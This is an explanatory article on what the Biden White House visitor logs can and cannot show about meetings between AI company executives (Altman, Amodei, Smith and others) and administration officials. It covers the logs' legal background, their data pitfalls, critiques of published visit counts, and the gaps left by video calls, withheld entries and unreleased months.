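# White House visitor logs as a record of AI executives' meetings with Biden officials

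## What are the Biden visitor logs, and what does an entry record?

The Biden White House visitor logs are spreadsheets of people whom the Secret Service cleared to enter the White House complex while Joe Biden was president. The complex consists of the White House, including the West Wing, and the nearby Eisenhower and New Executive Office Buildings. Between May 2021 and January 2025 the administration posted about 1.79 million entries, usually a month's worth at a time. Each entry is one row and normally records one person for one appointment, so a meeting with six visitors gives six entries.

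AI became a subject of White House policy during the Biden years, and reporters searched the visitor logs for the heads of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). The logs come from the Worker and Visitor Entry System (WAVES), which the Secret Service uses to check people at the gate. They are hard to interpret mostly because the system was designed for these security checks rather than for tracking executives' meetings.

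### Why publication was voluntary

No law required Biden to publish the logs as a whole, because of the outcome of a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. In August 2009 Judicial Watch, a conservative watchdog group, asked the Secret Service for every White House visitor record since Barack Obama took office that January. The Service refused, although it is an agency and had the records, and a district court ordered disclosure. In *Judicial Watch, Inc. v. United States Secret Service* (2013), Chief Judge Merrick Garland, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed most of that order.

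FOIA covers only records that an agency controls. The court's usual four-factor test of control was inconclusive, because one factor favored the Secret Service, one favored Judicial Watch, and two were unclear. Garland therefore relied on cases about documents that agencies held on behalf of Congress, which FOIA does not cover. Those cases depended on whether Congress had clearly meant to keep control, and the White House had declared the same intention about visitor records in a 2006 memorandum with the Secret Service. The case also raised a constitutional concern, because Congress had deliberately left the president's appointment calendar outside FOIA, and a full list of visitors comes close to being that calendar. Judicial Watch objected that any agency could now escape FOIA by signing a memorandum. Garland called this a serious argument but thought the case close to unique, because the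 president cannot keep visitors secret from the Secret Service without giving up its protection.

Records of visits to the president, the vice president and their close staff fall under the Presidential Records Act, which gives a sitting president almost complete control over them. Outsiders can request them under FOIA after five years, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and a president can delay their release for up to twelve years.

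The ruling has an exception that matters for AI. FOIA does cover records of visits to offices in the complex that are agencies in their own right, including the Office of Management and Budget and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2018) used this exception to obtain logs for four such offices from the first Trump administration, and OSTP released records of its own under Biden.

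Obama had started publishing the logs before Garland ruled. The White House (2009) announced that each month it would release records 90 to 120 days old, beginning with those created after September 15 of that year. The policy settled lawsuits by Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), another watchdog group. CREW's director, Melanie Sloan, later told the Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, that the White House had really wanted to avoid an appeals court decision that FOIA applied. The White House had released more than 5.02 million records by the end of 2015, according to Government Technology's *White House Publishes 5.02 Million Visitor Access Records* (2016).

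Presidents publish visitor logs voluntarily, and the Trump White House stopped on April 14, 2017, citing security and privacy. Its communications director, Michael Dubke, said in a statement carried by Government Technology that it would disclose only what FOIA required, a position Obama's lawyers had successfully defended in court. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a research group that collects government documents, called the security argument a lie in the group's *Trump Hides White House Visitor Logs* (2017), since nearly six million published Obama visits had caused no known harm. The Archive, CREW and the Knight First Amendment Institute sued but lost in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, according to the Archive's *President Biden Does Not Keep Visitor Logs for Private Residence* (2023).

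Biden resumed publishing White House visitor logs under a voluntary disclosure policy much like Obama's, with listed exceptions. The first release, on May 7, 2021, covered January 20 to 31.

### How large the logs are, and what fills them

That first release had 400 entries. In 2009, a White House spokesman told CBS News that up to 100,000 people visited each month. The pandemic kept the 2021 number low, as the White House said when it posted the file. The Hill's *White House posts visitor logs for first time since Obama* noted that many aides were working from home and meeting people by video, which creates no entry. Numbers stayed low for more than a year. There were 5,617 entries in July 2021, according to the White House's *July 2021 Visitor Log Records Posted* (2021), and only 1,185 in January 2022. In June 2023, there were 94,836.

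The White House's *Visitor Logs* page gives these totals:

| Appointments in | Entries |
|---|---|
| 2021 (from January 20) | 41,412 |
| 2022 | 322,830 |
| 2023 | 843,216 |
| All releases | 1,786,410 |

The remaining 578,952 entries are for later dates. There are about twenty times as many entries for 2023 as for 2021, so almost any group will seem to have gained access to the White House over those years. An AI executive with no entries in 2021 and several in 2023 may have become more important to the administration, but the increase may also reflect the building's reopening.

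Most of the growth in entries has little to do with policy. Entries rose from 27,938 in November 2022 to 87,061 in December, and from 39,888 to 122,138 between the same months of 2023, plausibly because of holiday parties and tours. The Center for Public Integrity analyzed Obama's logs in 2011 and found that two-thirds of more than a million names belonged to people on guided group tours. The share may not be the same in Biden's logs, but the entries look similar in kind. The Washington Times (2021) reported that the first batch included members of the Marine Band who played on Inauguration Day and a sign-language interpreter who came seven times. From January to October 2021, the three most common surnames among visitees (the officials whom visitors came to see) appear to belong to staff who arranged ceremonies and social events.

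OSTP's own records show even more clearly that an entry does not necessarily mean a meeting. Its release for February 2021, which comes from the same entry system, has twenty legible rows, ten of which describe the installation of a conference-room table.

### What is in an entry

An entry starts when a staff member with a White House pass submits a request with the visitor's name, the date and place of the visit, and some other details. The system sends these to the Secret Service for a background check. The spreadsheet lists the staff member as the "caller". On arrival the visitor normally gets a badge, and swiping it at the electronic readers by the entrances and exits adds the times to the entry. None of the information is recorded at the meeting itself.

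The White House published a key to the columns with the Obama releases, and the Biden files use the same column names. The table below lists the columns that matter for tracing a visit, with values from one of the earliest Biden entries, for the evening of January 26, 2021.

| Column | Meaning | Value in this entry |
|---|---|---|
| NAMELAST, NAMEFIRST, NAMEMID | Visitor's name | One person's name and middle initial |
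| UIN | Appointment number | U20190 |
| APPT_MADE_DATE | When the caller made the appointment | 19:51 |
| APPT_START_DATE | Scheduled start | 20:00 |
| APPT_END_DATE | Scheduled end | 23:59 |
| APPT_CANCEL_DATE | Date of cancellation, if any | Blank |
| TOA | Time of arrival | 19:58 |
| TOD | Time of departure | Blank |
| TOTAL_PEOPLE | People scheduled for the appointment | 1 |
| VISITEE_NAMELAST, VISITEE_NAMEFIRST | Person visited | A staff member |
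| MEETING_LOC, MEETING_ROOM | Building and room | White House, EW 121 |
| CALLER_NAME_LAST, CALLER_NAME_FIRST | Person who submitted the request | A different staff member |
| DESCRIPTION | Caller's comments | Blank |

Someone asked at 19:51 for a visitor to come in at 20:00, and the visitor was at the gate seven minutes after the request. The entry establishes the arrival but not how long the visitor stayed, because it has no departure time. The scheduled end of 23:59 looks like a default, since all six ordinary visitor rows in OSTP's February 2021 release also end at 23:59. Six of the sixteen rows in that release with an arrival time also lack a departure time.

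The entry also doesn't show why the visitor came or whether the named visitee was in the room. The logs have no column for the visitor's employer, job title or the subject of the meeting. The description field comes closest, but callers can leave it empty. The Center for Public Integrity counted more than 205,000 visits in Obama's logs with no description. Richard Trumka, then head of the AFL-CIO union federation, had at least four dozen entries, and twelve gave a reason. The White House told the Center that the Secret Service does not need a description for security and that supplying one would be an unnecessary burden. A bill introduced in the House in March 2023 would have required the president to publish the purpose of each visit and the name of each person the visitor met. The legislation tracker Bill Sponsor (2023) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to a committee on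 the day it was introduced.

### How searches and counts go wrong

A search for an AI executive starts with the name, which staff typed by hand. The George W. Bush Presidential Library's *White House Visitor's Log Records from January 20, 2001* warns that records from the same system contain misspellings, empty fields and names spelled in several ways. Obama's logs listed one Treasury adviser as both Lewis Sachs and Lee Sachs, so a search for Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would need to cover "Samuel" as well.

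Namesakes can cause false matches. Obama's early releases listed a William Ayers and a Jeremiah Wright, but neither was the man whom opponents had tied to Obama. The next month's release listed a Louis Farrakhan and a James Taylor, and the White House had to explain that the famous men with those names had not visited. The logs have no employer column, so a reporter has to confirm a visitor's identity through the company or from who else was on the appointment, which takes most of the effort when an executive has a common name.

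Searching by the person visited is worse, because a surname search probably misses most visits to the president. A community notebook that merges the files for January to October 2021 has 21,334 rows, including nine repeated column headings. The visitee's surname is blank in 3,708 rows. The first-name field contains "POTUS" (the president) in 3,406 rows, "FLOTUS" (the first lady) in 131 and "VPOTUS" (the vice president) in 115, for a total of 3,652. Because the two totals are so close, nearly all the blank surnames are probably visits to one of these three people, although this is an inference from the totals and not a row-by-row check. "Biden" appears as a visitee's surname in only 38 rows.

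The building codes can also mislead. The Eisenhower Executive Office Building appears as "EEOB" in 837 rows and as "OEOB", from its former name, in 10,326. Filtering only for "EEOB" misses more than nine-tenths of the building's rows.

Even when the visitee's name is spelled correctly, it may not be the name of the person the visitor came to see. The Center for Public Integrity found that junior aides in the Obama White House routinely listed themselves as visitees for their superiors' guests. Rahm Emanuel, Obama's first chief of staff, had fewer than 500 entries, while three young aides who scheduled his meetings had more than 2,600 between them. The White House explained that such aides are often the point of contact for senior officials' guests and receive them on arrival. An entry that shows an AI executive visiting an unknown aide may therefore reflect a meeting with a senior official.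 An entry marked "POTUS" may reflect a reception, since most of the more than 50,000 names listed in Obama's logs as visiting the president came from some 600 ceremonial or social gatherings.

Counting rows can overstate the number of meetings. More than 3,600 people attended the Fourth of July celebration in 2010, and counting rows would treat each attendee as having visited the president. The appointment number helps with small meetings. In OSTP (2021), three people who came on February 5 share one number, and each of their rows has "3" under total people. They should be counted as one appointment with three visitors, but adding up that column would give nine. The rule of one entry per person per appointment can also fail. On February 10, a worker badged in at 7:39, left at 8:59 and came back at 9:05, which produced two rows for the same appointment.

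Some people listed in the logs never came. Four of OSTP's twenty rows have no arrival time, and the Center for Public Integrity found more than 200,000 such entries in Obama's logs. The actor Ryan Gosling had an entry for a West Wing event in October 2009, but his representative said he did not go. A blank arrival time usually indicates a no-show, but the Center could not be certain in any given case because a gap in the gate record would look the same. An executive's name on a row without an arrival time is good evidence that someone in the White House arranged a visit. A reporter needs other evidence, such as a photograph, a press statement or an attendee's account, to say that the visit took place.

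## What did reporters find about AI executives?

During the Obama administration, reporters and activists were already searching visitor logs for technology executives. The best-known example is *Google's White House Meetings*, published in April 2016 by the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group. It counted 427 visits by Google and "associated entities" between January 2009 and October 31, 2015, excluding state dinners, parties and industry conferences. At least 169 Google employees and 182 White House officials took part.

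Of the 427 visits counted for Google, Google's own employees made 363. The other 64, about 15%, were by people from companies that Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, owned alone. One of these companies, the data firm Civis Analytics, had at least 51 meetings and helped repair the government's HealthCare.gov website. The group inferred the meetings' likely topics from attendees' jobs and public records requests.

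A companion profile, the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt*, reports that Schmidt had at least 18 meetings with Obama or other top officials from 2009 to 2015, including four with Obama. The count leaves out large meetings and social events, which matters because a later article about Microsoft used that count as a benchmark.

### A count of eight executives

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Microsoft President Visited White House Dozens Of Times* is mainly about Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, but the foundation also searched Biden's visitor logs for seven chief executives. The foundation is a conservative news service, though it describes itself as nonpartisan.

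| Executive | Company | Visits |
|---|---|---|
| Brad Smith | Microsoft (president) | 30 |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 10 |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 6 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 6 |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 6, since January 24, 2023 |
| Andy Jassy | Amazon | 3 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Inflection AI | 3 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 0 |

The article must date from early 2024, because it cites October 2023 entries for Smith, which the White House released on January 30, 2024, and calls Suleyman the head of Inflection, a job he left for Microsoft that March. Its count therefore runs from January 2021 to October or perhaps November 2023. With the October file, the White House had posted 1,045,432 entries, less than 60% of the eventual total, so none of these figures covers Biden's whole term.

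The article describes about ten of Smith's 30 visits. Two were to see Biden, at a meeting of 20 people in January 2022 and a large gathering that December. Smith saw Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, twice in February 2023, and Sullivan's deputy Anne Neuberger three times between July 2021 and April 2023. Smith also saw Steve Ricchetti, a longtime Biden aide, in April 2022; Lael Brainard, the director of the National Economic Council, in April 2023; and Arati Prabhakar, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, in May 2023.

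Several more entries date from September and October 2023, shortly before Biden signed an executive order on AI. The article notes this timing and also reports political donations, including $50,000 that Smith gave to a Biden fundraising committee in August 2023. Neither the timing nor the donations show whether the visits changed policy.

The article calls the meetings with Sullivan and Brainard "private", which is an interpretation. A log entry names only one visitee, so a lone visitor may have met one official or several.

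### How well the count holds up

Brad Smith is a common name, and the reporter does not describe how he or she excluded other Brad Smiths, or say whether the 30 visits include appointments without an arrival time. Counting either could make the number too high.

The article also calls Ricchetti the White House Counsel, who is the president's official lawyer, but he was counselor to the president, a senior adviser. The White House (2023) named Stuart Delery as White House Counsel in its list of participants in an AI meeting on May 4, 2023. The error matters because people who read the logs often have to guess the subject of a meeting from the official's job. The wrong title suggests a legal matter, when a meeting with a senior adviser could be about almost anything.

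The comparison with Schmidt is worse because the two totals were counted differently. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, Smith visited the Biden White House 30 times, far more than Schmidt's 18 visits under Obama. Schmidt's total leaves out large meetings and social events, a rule that would exclude at least one of Smith's visits and possibly the 20-person meeting too. The article describes only eight smaller meetings, so Smith's total under that rule could be anywhere from eight to 29.

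Smith may still have been the more frequent visitor, but comparing 30 with 18 is a poor way to show it. Schmidt's meetings span almost seven years, at a rate of fewer than three a year. Eight meetings for Smith in the 33 months to October 2023 would be about the same rate, and the pandemic kept most visitors away for part of that time. Smith would be ahead if any of the other 20 visits were small meetings.

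The article also contrasts Smith with the heads of other AI companies, who have "far fewer entries". Smith oversees Microsoft's legal and government affairs, so meeting officials is a large part of the job. The other seven people in the table are chief executives. Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has the same number of visits as Altman and Amodei and fewer than Pichai. A fairer test would compare Smith with the people who handle government affairs at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but the article has no figures for them.

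A visit by the head of an AI company does not necessarily concern AI. Neuberger was responsible for cybersecurity as well as emerging technology. Her meetings with Smith began in the same summer that Biden brought the heads of the largest technology companies to the East Room to discuss cyberattacks. ProPublica reported that the administration wanted concrete commitments from Microsoft, Amazon, Apple, Google and others. Microsoft had more to prove than most, because its security lapses had contributed to some of the intrusions. The East Room meeting probably explains one visit each by Nadella, Pichai and Jassy, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

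Nobody who attended Smith's meetings told the Daily Caller News Foundation what they were about. Microsoft declined to comment, and the White House and OpenAI did not respond. The article's only outside commentator, Jake Denton of the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused Microsoft of "exploiting the administration's incompetence for its own gain". This was his opinion of Microsoft's motives, and the article does not say he knew anything about the meetings.

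### Elon Musk's visit in September 2023

There is much better evidence about one visit by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and owns the AI company xAI, because White House officials agreed to talk about it.

On September 13, 2023, Musk was in Washington for a meeting about AI with lawmakers and other executives at the Capitol, and he also went to the West Wing that day. The White House released its visitor log entries for September in late December, in a file of 70,308 rows. NBC News reported the visit on February 21, 2024, about eight weeks after the entry became public.

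A Bloomberg article in Fortune distinguishes what the log showed from what an official said. The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk Visited the White House—but Didn’t Meet With Joe Biden* reports that Tesla executive Rohan Patel also visited.

| Fact | Source |
|---|---|
| Musk was in the West Wing on September 13, 2023 | Visitor logs |
| Patel accompanied Musk | Probably the visitor logs, which would not give Patel's employer |
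| Musk met senior aides who worked on technology policy | White House official |
| Musk did not meet Biden | White House official |
| The subject was AI | White House official |
| Musk made no other visit to the Biden White House | White House official |

Someone with only the log could easily have guessed, wrongly, that the September meeting was about electric vehicles. Patel directed public policy and business development at Tesla and had previously worked in the White House, and that January Musk had met two Biden officials outside the White House complex to discuss electric vehicles. The meeting at the Capitol suggested that the subject was AI, but the official's account was needed to establish it.

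That account came only from the White House, whose spokeswoman Robyn Patterson described the visit as one of many meetings staff held with people in technology, academia, government and civil society while Biden prepared his action on AI safety. This explanation suited the White House, which was presenting the executive order as the product of wide consultation. Musk's representatives did not immediately answer Bloomberg's request for comment. Still, Patterson linked the meeting to AI policy on the record, which no one did for Smith's 30 visits.

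### What announced events explain

The best-known AI meeting of the Biden years was public before the visitor logs covering it came out. On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine other senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Nadella and Pichai, and Biden dropped by. The White House published the full list of participants the same day and gave three topics: how open the companies should be about their AI systems, how to test those systems, and how to protect them from attackers.

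The White House released the corresponding entries almost four months later, on August 30, among the 83,402 in *May 2023 Visitor Log Records Posted* (2023). They could confirm the visitors' names and perhaps add arrival times. The press release is a much better source for this meeting because the entries could not have shown that the four executives met ten officials and, briefly, the president.

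Zuckerberg was not at the meeting. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited* (Mollman, 2023) cites an official who told CNN that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products. Zuckerberg's count of zero therefore partly reflects whom the White House chose to invite, and it does not show whether Meta wanted a meeting.

One of Altman's visits was social. LittleSis' *Sam Altman and Joe Biden have/had a social relationship*, an entry in a database of ties between powerful people, lists Altman as a guest at the White House state dinner Biden hosted for Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, in June 2023. The White House (2023) released that month's visitor logs on September 30. The Tech Transparency Project would have left the dinner out of its count.

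If the count of six includes both events, the May meeting and the dinner account for two of Altman's visits, and the May meeting accounts for one of Amodei's six. The subjects of Altman's other four visits and Amodei's other five are unknown, though some may have been for other public events, such as the White House's July 2023 announcement of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. These sources fall well short of showing that either man had six policy discussions, and at least one of Altman's visits probably had another purpose.

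### Counts for whole companies

Other searches covered technology companies in general. BizPac Review, a conservative website, summarized a Daily Mail count of at least 38 visits by senior executives of large technology companies between July 2021 and September 2022. Apple executives made 16 visits, including five by the chief executive, Tim Cook. Executives of Google and its parent Alphabet made nine, and Meta executives made seven, even though Zuckerberg's count was zero.

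The critics in that story were worried about antitrust law, and the period it covered ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Technology executives were already visiting the White House two or three times a month and had plenty to discuss besides AI, so it would be a mistake to attribute all their later visits to the new interest in AI.

Apple's case shows that a large number of visits may reveal little about AI in particular. AppleInsider's *Cook's charm offensive* reports a New York Post count of at least 87 visits by Apple's executives and lobbyists during Biden's term. Cook made 11 of them, one more than Pichai in the earlier count, although the Post covered a longer period. At least two of Cook's visits were for state dinners, including the one for Modi. He was not among the four chief executives at the AI meeting in May 2023.

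*The List*, published by the Foundation for Freedom Online after Biden left office, counts 207 meetings between Microsoft or OpenAI and the administration in the visitor logs. The foundation is an advocacy group that campaigns against what it regards as government-backed censorship. The headline attributes all 207 meetings to Microsoft, but 62 were OpenAI's, which leaves 145 for Microsoft. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, but the two companies had separate staff and their own policy interests.

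The group found that Altman attended six meetings and Nadella seven. The Daily Caller News Foundation had earlier counted six for each, when the White House had released many fewer entries. If both counts used the same method, all of Altman's visits in the published logs fell between January 24, 2023 and late that year. But his totals could also match by coincidence, since a list of "meetings" might leave out the state dinner and include a later visit.

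OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, attended six of the company's 62 meetings. A reporter who searched only for his name would have missed about nine-tenths of them.

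## Which contacts do the logs leave out?

Even a search for every OpenAI employee would find only those who visited the White House complex in person during months for which the White House published records. AI companies and Biden officials also dealt with each other in ways that left no entry in the published logs.

### Video calls

Early in Biden's term, video calls replaced many visits. In February 2021, Open the Government drafted a letter asking the White House to publish logs of its "virtual visitors". Twelve organizations and Walter Shaub, a former director of the Office of Government Ethics, backed the letter, according to Axios' *White House urged to disclose virtual "visitors"* (2021). They wanted the logs to list each participant's name and affiliation, the date, the staff involved and a general description of the topic. Such logs would have recorded an AI company's contacts better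 than the ordinary ones.

In March, a White House official told Politico that it would not release records of virtual meetings "in the same way that previous administrations didn't release phone logs", a statement Fox News also carried. The comparison is accurate, since neither callers nor video participants pass through the gate. But when the White House was promising to publish records of its in-person meetings, it was holding unusually few of them.

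In *President Biden*, the political scientists Sollenberger and Rozell suggested that the White House might fear demands for its phone logs next. Jordan Libowitz, a spokesman for CREW, told the Washington Post's Brown (2023), in *Presidents don’t track private house guests*, that the public should get visitor, phone and video logs together, as a complete list of who had access to senior officials.

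In the summer of 2021, in a report accompanying its spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee told the Executive Office of the President to "explore the feasibility" of disclosing its virtual visitors and to brief the committee within 120 days of the bill becoming law. Axios' *House targets secret White House visitors* overstated this instruction, reporting that the committee had directed the White House to reveal all its virtual visitors since Inauguration Day. Mike Quigley, the Illinois Democrat who added the instruction, called the lack of virtual logs a loophole. Instructions in a committee report do not bind the White House, though agencies usually take them seriously because they need the committee's approval for their budgets every year.

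The final spending law left the request in place. U.S. Congress' *Financial Services and General Government Appropriations Act, 2022* (2022), the statement explaining that part of the law, kept the House committee's instructions in force unless it specifically contradicted them. Its entry for the Office of Administration, where the committee had put the request, does not mention virtual visitors. Biden signed the law on March 15, 2022, so the briefing was due by mid-July. There is no public sign that the briefing took place, and the White House never published a virtual visitor log. The White House could have complied fully by explaining to the committee why disclosure was impractical.

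This omission probably affects some AI companies more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so their executives had more reason to use video than a lobbyist with an office a few blocks from the White House. Altman's first visit in the Daily Caller News Foundation's count was on January 24, 2023. The logs cannot show whether he or anyone else at OpenAI had talked to White House staff by video before then.

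### Meetings outside the complex

White House officials also meet people elsewhere. On January 27, 2023, two senior Biden aides, John Podesta and Mitch Landrieu, met Elon Musk at Tesla's office in downtown Washington. They discussed how Biden's infrastructure and climate laws could help increase production of electric vehicles and charging stations, according to Superville (2023) in the Associated Press article *Elon Musk sets aside his strained relationship with Joe Biden*. The White House press secretary confirmed the meeting. WAVES would have no record of it because it took place outside the White House.

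The White House's later statement that Musk visited only once can therefore be true, even though he had at least two meetings with senior White House aides in 2023. The January meeting was not about AI, but the logs would also omit a meeting about AI held at a company's office.

The logs also leave out visits to federal departments. The voluntary disclosure policy covers the White House complex and White House business at the Naval Observatory, where the vice president lives. It does not cover the Commerce Department, which wrote the export rules for AI chips, or the Energy Department, which helps data center developers find power. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Nvidia Executives Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Officials* (2024) reports that company executives had been meeting government officials for months about issues including the national security risks of foreign capital. Any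 of those meetings held at a department or by video would not appear in the logs.

The logs also leave out visits to Biden's own houses. He spent most weekends at his home in Wilmington, Delaware, according to Brown. When lawyers and investigators found classified documents there, Republicans demanded the visitor log, but the White House and the Secret Service said they did not keep one. The National Security Archive noted that this matched Trump's practice at his private properties, and in 2020 a federal judge had ruled that Trump's Mar-a-Lago resort did not have to release its visitor records. So official logs cannot show whether an AI executive ever met Biden in Delaware.

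Quigley reintroduced a bill in March 2023 to make visitor logs compulsory wherever the president or vice president regularly does official business, according to Government Executive's *Public Trust in Government is Low* (2023). Quigley's office said that would include the Delaware home if Biden regularly worked there. Congress did not pass the bill. Such a law would still miss some meetings. Lauren Harper of the National Security Archive conceded to Brown that an official can always meet someone at the Starbucks across the street, but still thought the logs were very useful to reporters and researchers.

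### Visits the White House withheld

Some people came through the gate in months that the White House did publish, but are still missing. The White House policy allows it to withhold the entries of:

- staff members, including new staff who came in as visitors before they had a badge
- people whose entries would threaten national security if released
- purely personal guests of the president's and vice president's families
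- people at "a small group of particularly sensitive meetings", such as potential Supreme Court nominees

The policy also removes personal details, such as dates of birth, from the entries it does release.

The staff exception is probably harmless, but it can hide someone's move into government. OSTP's own release for February 2021 lists an appointment for an Alondra R. Nelson. She is presumably the sociologist whom Biden had just chosen as the office's deputy director, and who later led its work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under the policy, the White House could have left the same appointment out of its logs.

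The national security exception matters more for AI, because the National Security Council worked on AI policy throughout these years. The White House did not use the exception for everyone who visited security officials. The logs include Brad Smith's meetings with Jake Sullivan and Anne Neuberger, for example. But the White House never promised to say how many entries it withheld under the exception, or to release them later, so outsiders cannot estimate how many visits by AI companies are missing.

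The White House promised to disclose each month how many records of sensitive meetings it had withheld, "if any", and to release them once they were no longer sensitive. Several of the monthly notices, from *May 2022 Visitor Log Records Posted* (2022) to *June 2024 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024), don't give this number. The main page of the archived logs doesn't give one either.

The words "if any" make it unclear whether the White House had no withheld meetings to report in those months or had stopped reporting them. OSTP avoided this ambiguity in its February 2021 release by stating its counts even when they were zero. It reported that it had removed no entries under one legal exemption and redacted one under another.

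### The delay, and the months that never came out

For most of Biden's term the White House posted each month's entries about three months later. It fell behind in the second half of 2024.

| Visits in | Posted | Days after the month ended |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | August 30, 2022 | 91 |
| July 2023 | October 30, 2023 | 91 |
| October 2023 | January 30, 2024 | 91 |
| June 2024 | October 4, 2024 | 96 |
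| July 2024 | November 29, 2024 | 121 |
| August 2024 | January 10, 2025 | 132 |

Even the normal delay was too long for anyone to use the logs to follow a decision as officials made it. Biden signed the executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The White House's *July 2023 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2023) came out the same day, so the newest public entries were from July. The last entries from before the order came out three months after he signed it, with the White House's *October 2023 Visitor Logs Records Posted* (2024).

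The longer delay in 2024 drew attention because Biden gave up his campaign for re-election that July, and people wanted to know who had come to see him. Fox News (2024) reported in mid-November that the July entries were still missing. Andrew Bates, a White House spokesman, said they would come out "in the near future" but did not explain the delay. The White House posted them on November 29.

The next release, on January 10, 2025, covered August 2024 and was the last. The official totals are consistent with this. The White House notice for July 2024 gave a running total of 1,742,627 entries, and the final total on the archived page is 1,786,410. The difference of 43,783 is only about one month of entries, close to the 44,452 for August 2023.

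The White House therefore posted no entries for visits from September 1, 2024 to January 20, 2025, almost a tenth of Biden's term. The share of entries missing is probably larger, since September to December 2023 had 315,649 entries, more than a third of that year's total.

Most of this gap would have existed even without the slowdown. With the usual 91-day delay, the October 2024 entries would have come out at the end of January 2025, after Biden had left office. But the September entries would have come out around December 30, and they would have covered one of the term's largest meetings between AI companies and senior officials.

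That meeting took place on September 12, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Nvidia Discuss AI Infrastructure Needs With Biden Team* (2024) places it at the White House, and the White House (2024) published a list of participants the same day, with 12 people from industry and 18 from government. The AI and cloud companies sent:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia
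- Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent, Alphabet
- Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business
- Brad Smith of Microsoft
- Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer
- Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI

The others from industry represented power companies, a data center operator and an electricity research institute. The government attendees were White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, Sullivan, Podesta, Lael Brainard, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm. The group discussed clean energy, permits and workers for large AI data centers. That day, the White House announced a task force on data center infrastructure and more help for the authorities that issue permits.

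Any total from the published logs undercounts visits by Altman, Amodei and Smith during Biden's term by at least one each. This error is easy to correct because the White House named everyone who came to the September meeting. The absence of records for unannounced meetings is a greater loss. On January 14, 2025, Biden signed an executive order on AI infrastructure, the subject of the September meeting. If executives returned to the complex in the four months between to discuss the details, no published entries record those visits.

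### How outsiders could fill the gaps

The unpublished entries still exist, since the White House committed to preserving them under federal records laws. Anyone can request them from January 20, 2030, when the five-year wait for presidential records ends.

Someone asked Obama's presidential library for visitor records on six people, including Lee Raymond and Rex Tillerson, both former heads of the oil company ExxonMobil. The Obama Presidential Library's *White House Visitor Logs for Lee Raymond, Randy Randol, Rex Tillerson* lists 335 items. Of these, 32 came from WAVES, and the library released part of every one. The other 303 came from the shared drives of White House offices, and the library withheld 295 of them completely. This is a single case, but it suggests that a request about Altman in 2030 would produce entries much more readily than documents about what he discussed.

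A request could also take years. A National Archives notice that appears to date from 2026 proposes to open one WAVES item about Jim Ryan, a former attorney general of Illinois, in response to a request with a 2022 case number. At that pace, someone who requested the September 2024 entries on the first possible day would get them in about 2034.

The public does not have to wait for the visitor records of the few offices that FOIA covers. Public Citizen's *Win* (2018) announced a settlement under which four of them would post their logs: OSTP, the Office of Management and Budget, the Council on Environmental Quality and the Office of National Drug Control Policy. Before the lawsuit, the Secret Service had sent the records to a White House office that FOIA does not cover and deleted its own copies. Under the new procedure, according to Public Citizen's *Visitor logs from four key White House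 complex agencies are made public*, the Secret Service would send the records to the White House each month. The White House had a week to sort and return them, and the four offices then had a month to post them. The first batch, in April 2018, had 2,135 entries.

OSTP kept releasing its visitor records through the end of Trump's first term and into Biden's. It released records for December 2020, the last days of January 2021 and February 2021, but there is no sign of anything later. OSTP's *2022 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (Wallace, 2022) gives staff lists as an example of what the office posts, and its *2024 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Annual Report* (Wallace, 2024) adds calendar entries, but neither mentions visitor logs. OSTP may have stopped because a separate release seemed redundant once the White House began publishing entries for the whole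 complex in May 2021.

The White House entries end in September 2024, so a FOIA request to OSTP could add the names of people who visited it between then and January 2025. But it would probably not recover the entries for the September 12 meeting, since none of the 18 officials on the White House list came from OSTP or the other three offices.

Officials' calendars are more promising. Raimondo and Granholm ran departments that are subject to FOIA, so anyone can request their calendars now. Their calendars can also list video calls and meetings in other buildings, which WAVES does not record.

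## Do visits show influence on AI policy?

The main argument that visits shaped AI policy is based on their timing. Brad Smith has several entries in September and October 2023, and Biden signed the executive order on AI on October 30. It required developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government. Smith had published a plan for regulating AI that May, and he praised the order as "another critical step forward in the governance of AI technology". Jake Denton, the Heritage Foundation analyst, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the White House had no real strategy and that Microsoft was "happily filling the vacuum to shape policy in its own interests".

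Microsoft may have wanted rules that would burden its rivals, since large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones. But the visits provide very little evidence that it did.

### What the timing can show

Smith visited 30 times in about 33 months, so he would probably have visited once or twice in the two months before almost any White House announcement. "Several" visits may be more than usual, but the article gives neither the exact number nor the officials he saw. The log entries don't list the subject of a meeting, and Smith also had cybersecurity and other business with the White House.

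Even a clear increase in visits would be hard to interpret. In *Corporate Lobbying of Bureaucrats*, Lowry and Volkova (2025) found that companies lobby an agency more when it starts issuing more rules that affect their business, and also when it investigates them or grants special exemptions. They interpret the first pattern as an exchange of information and the second as seeking favors. Visits before a major AI order fit either motive. Officials drafting the order would want to know how Microsoft tests its models, and Microsoft would want to know what the order would contain.

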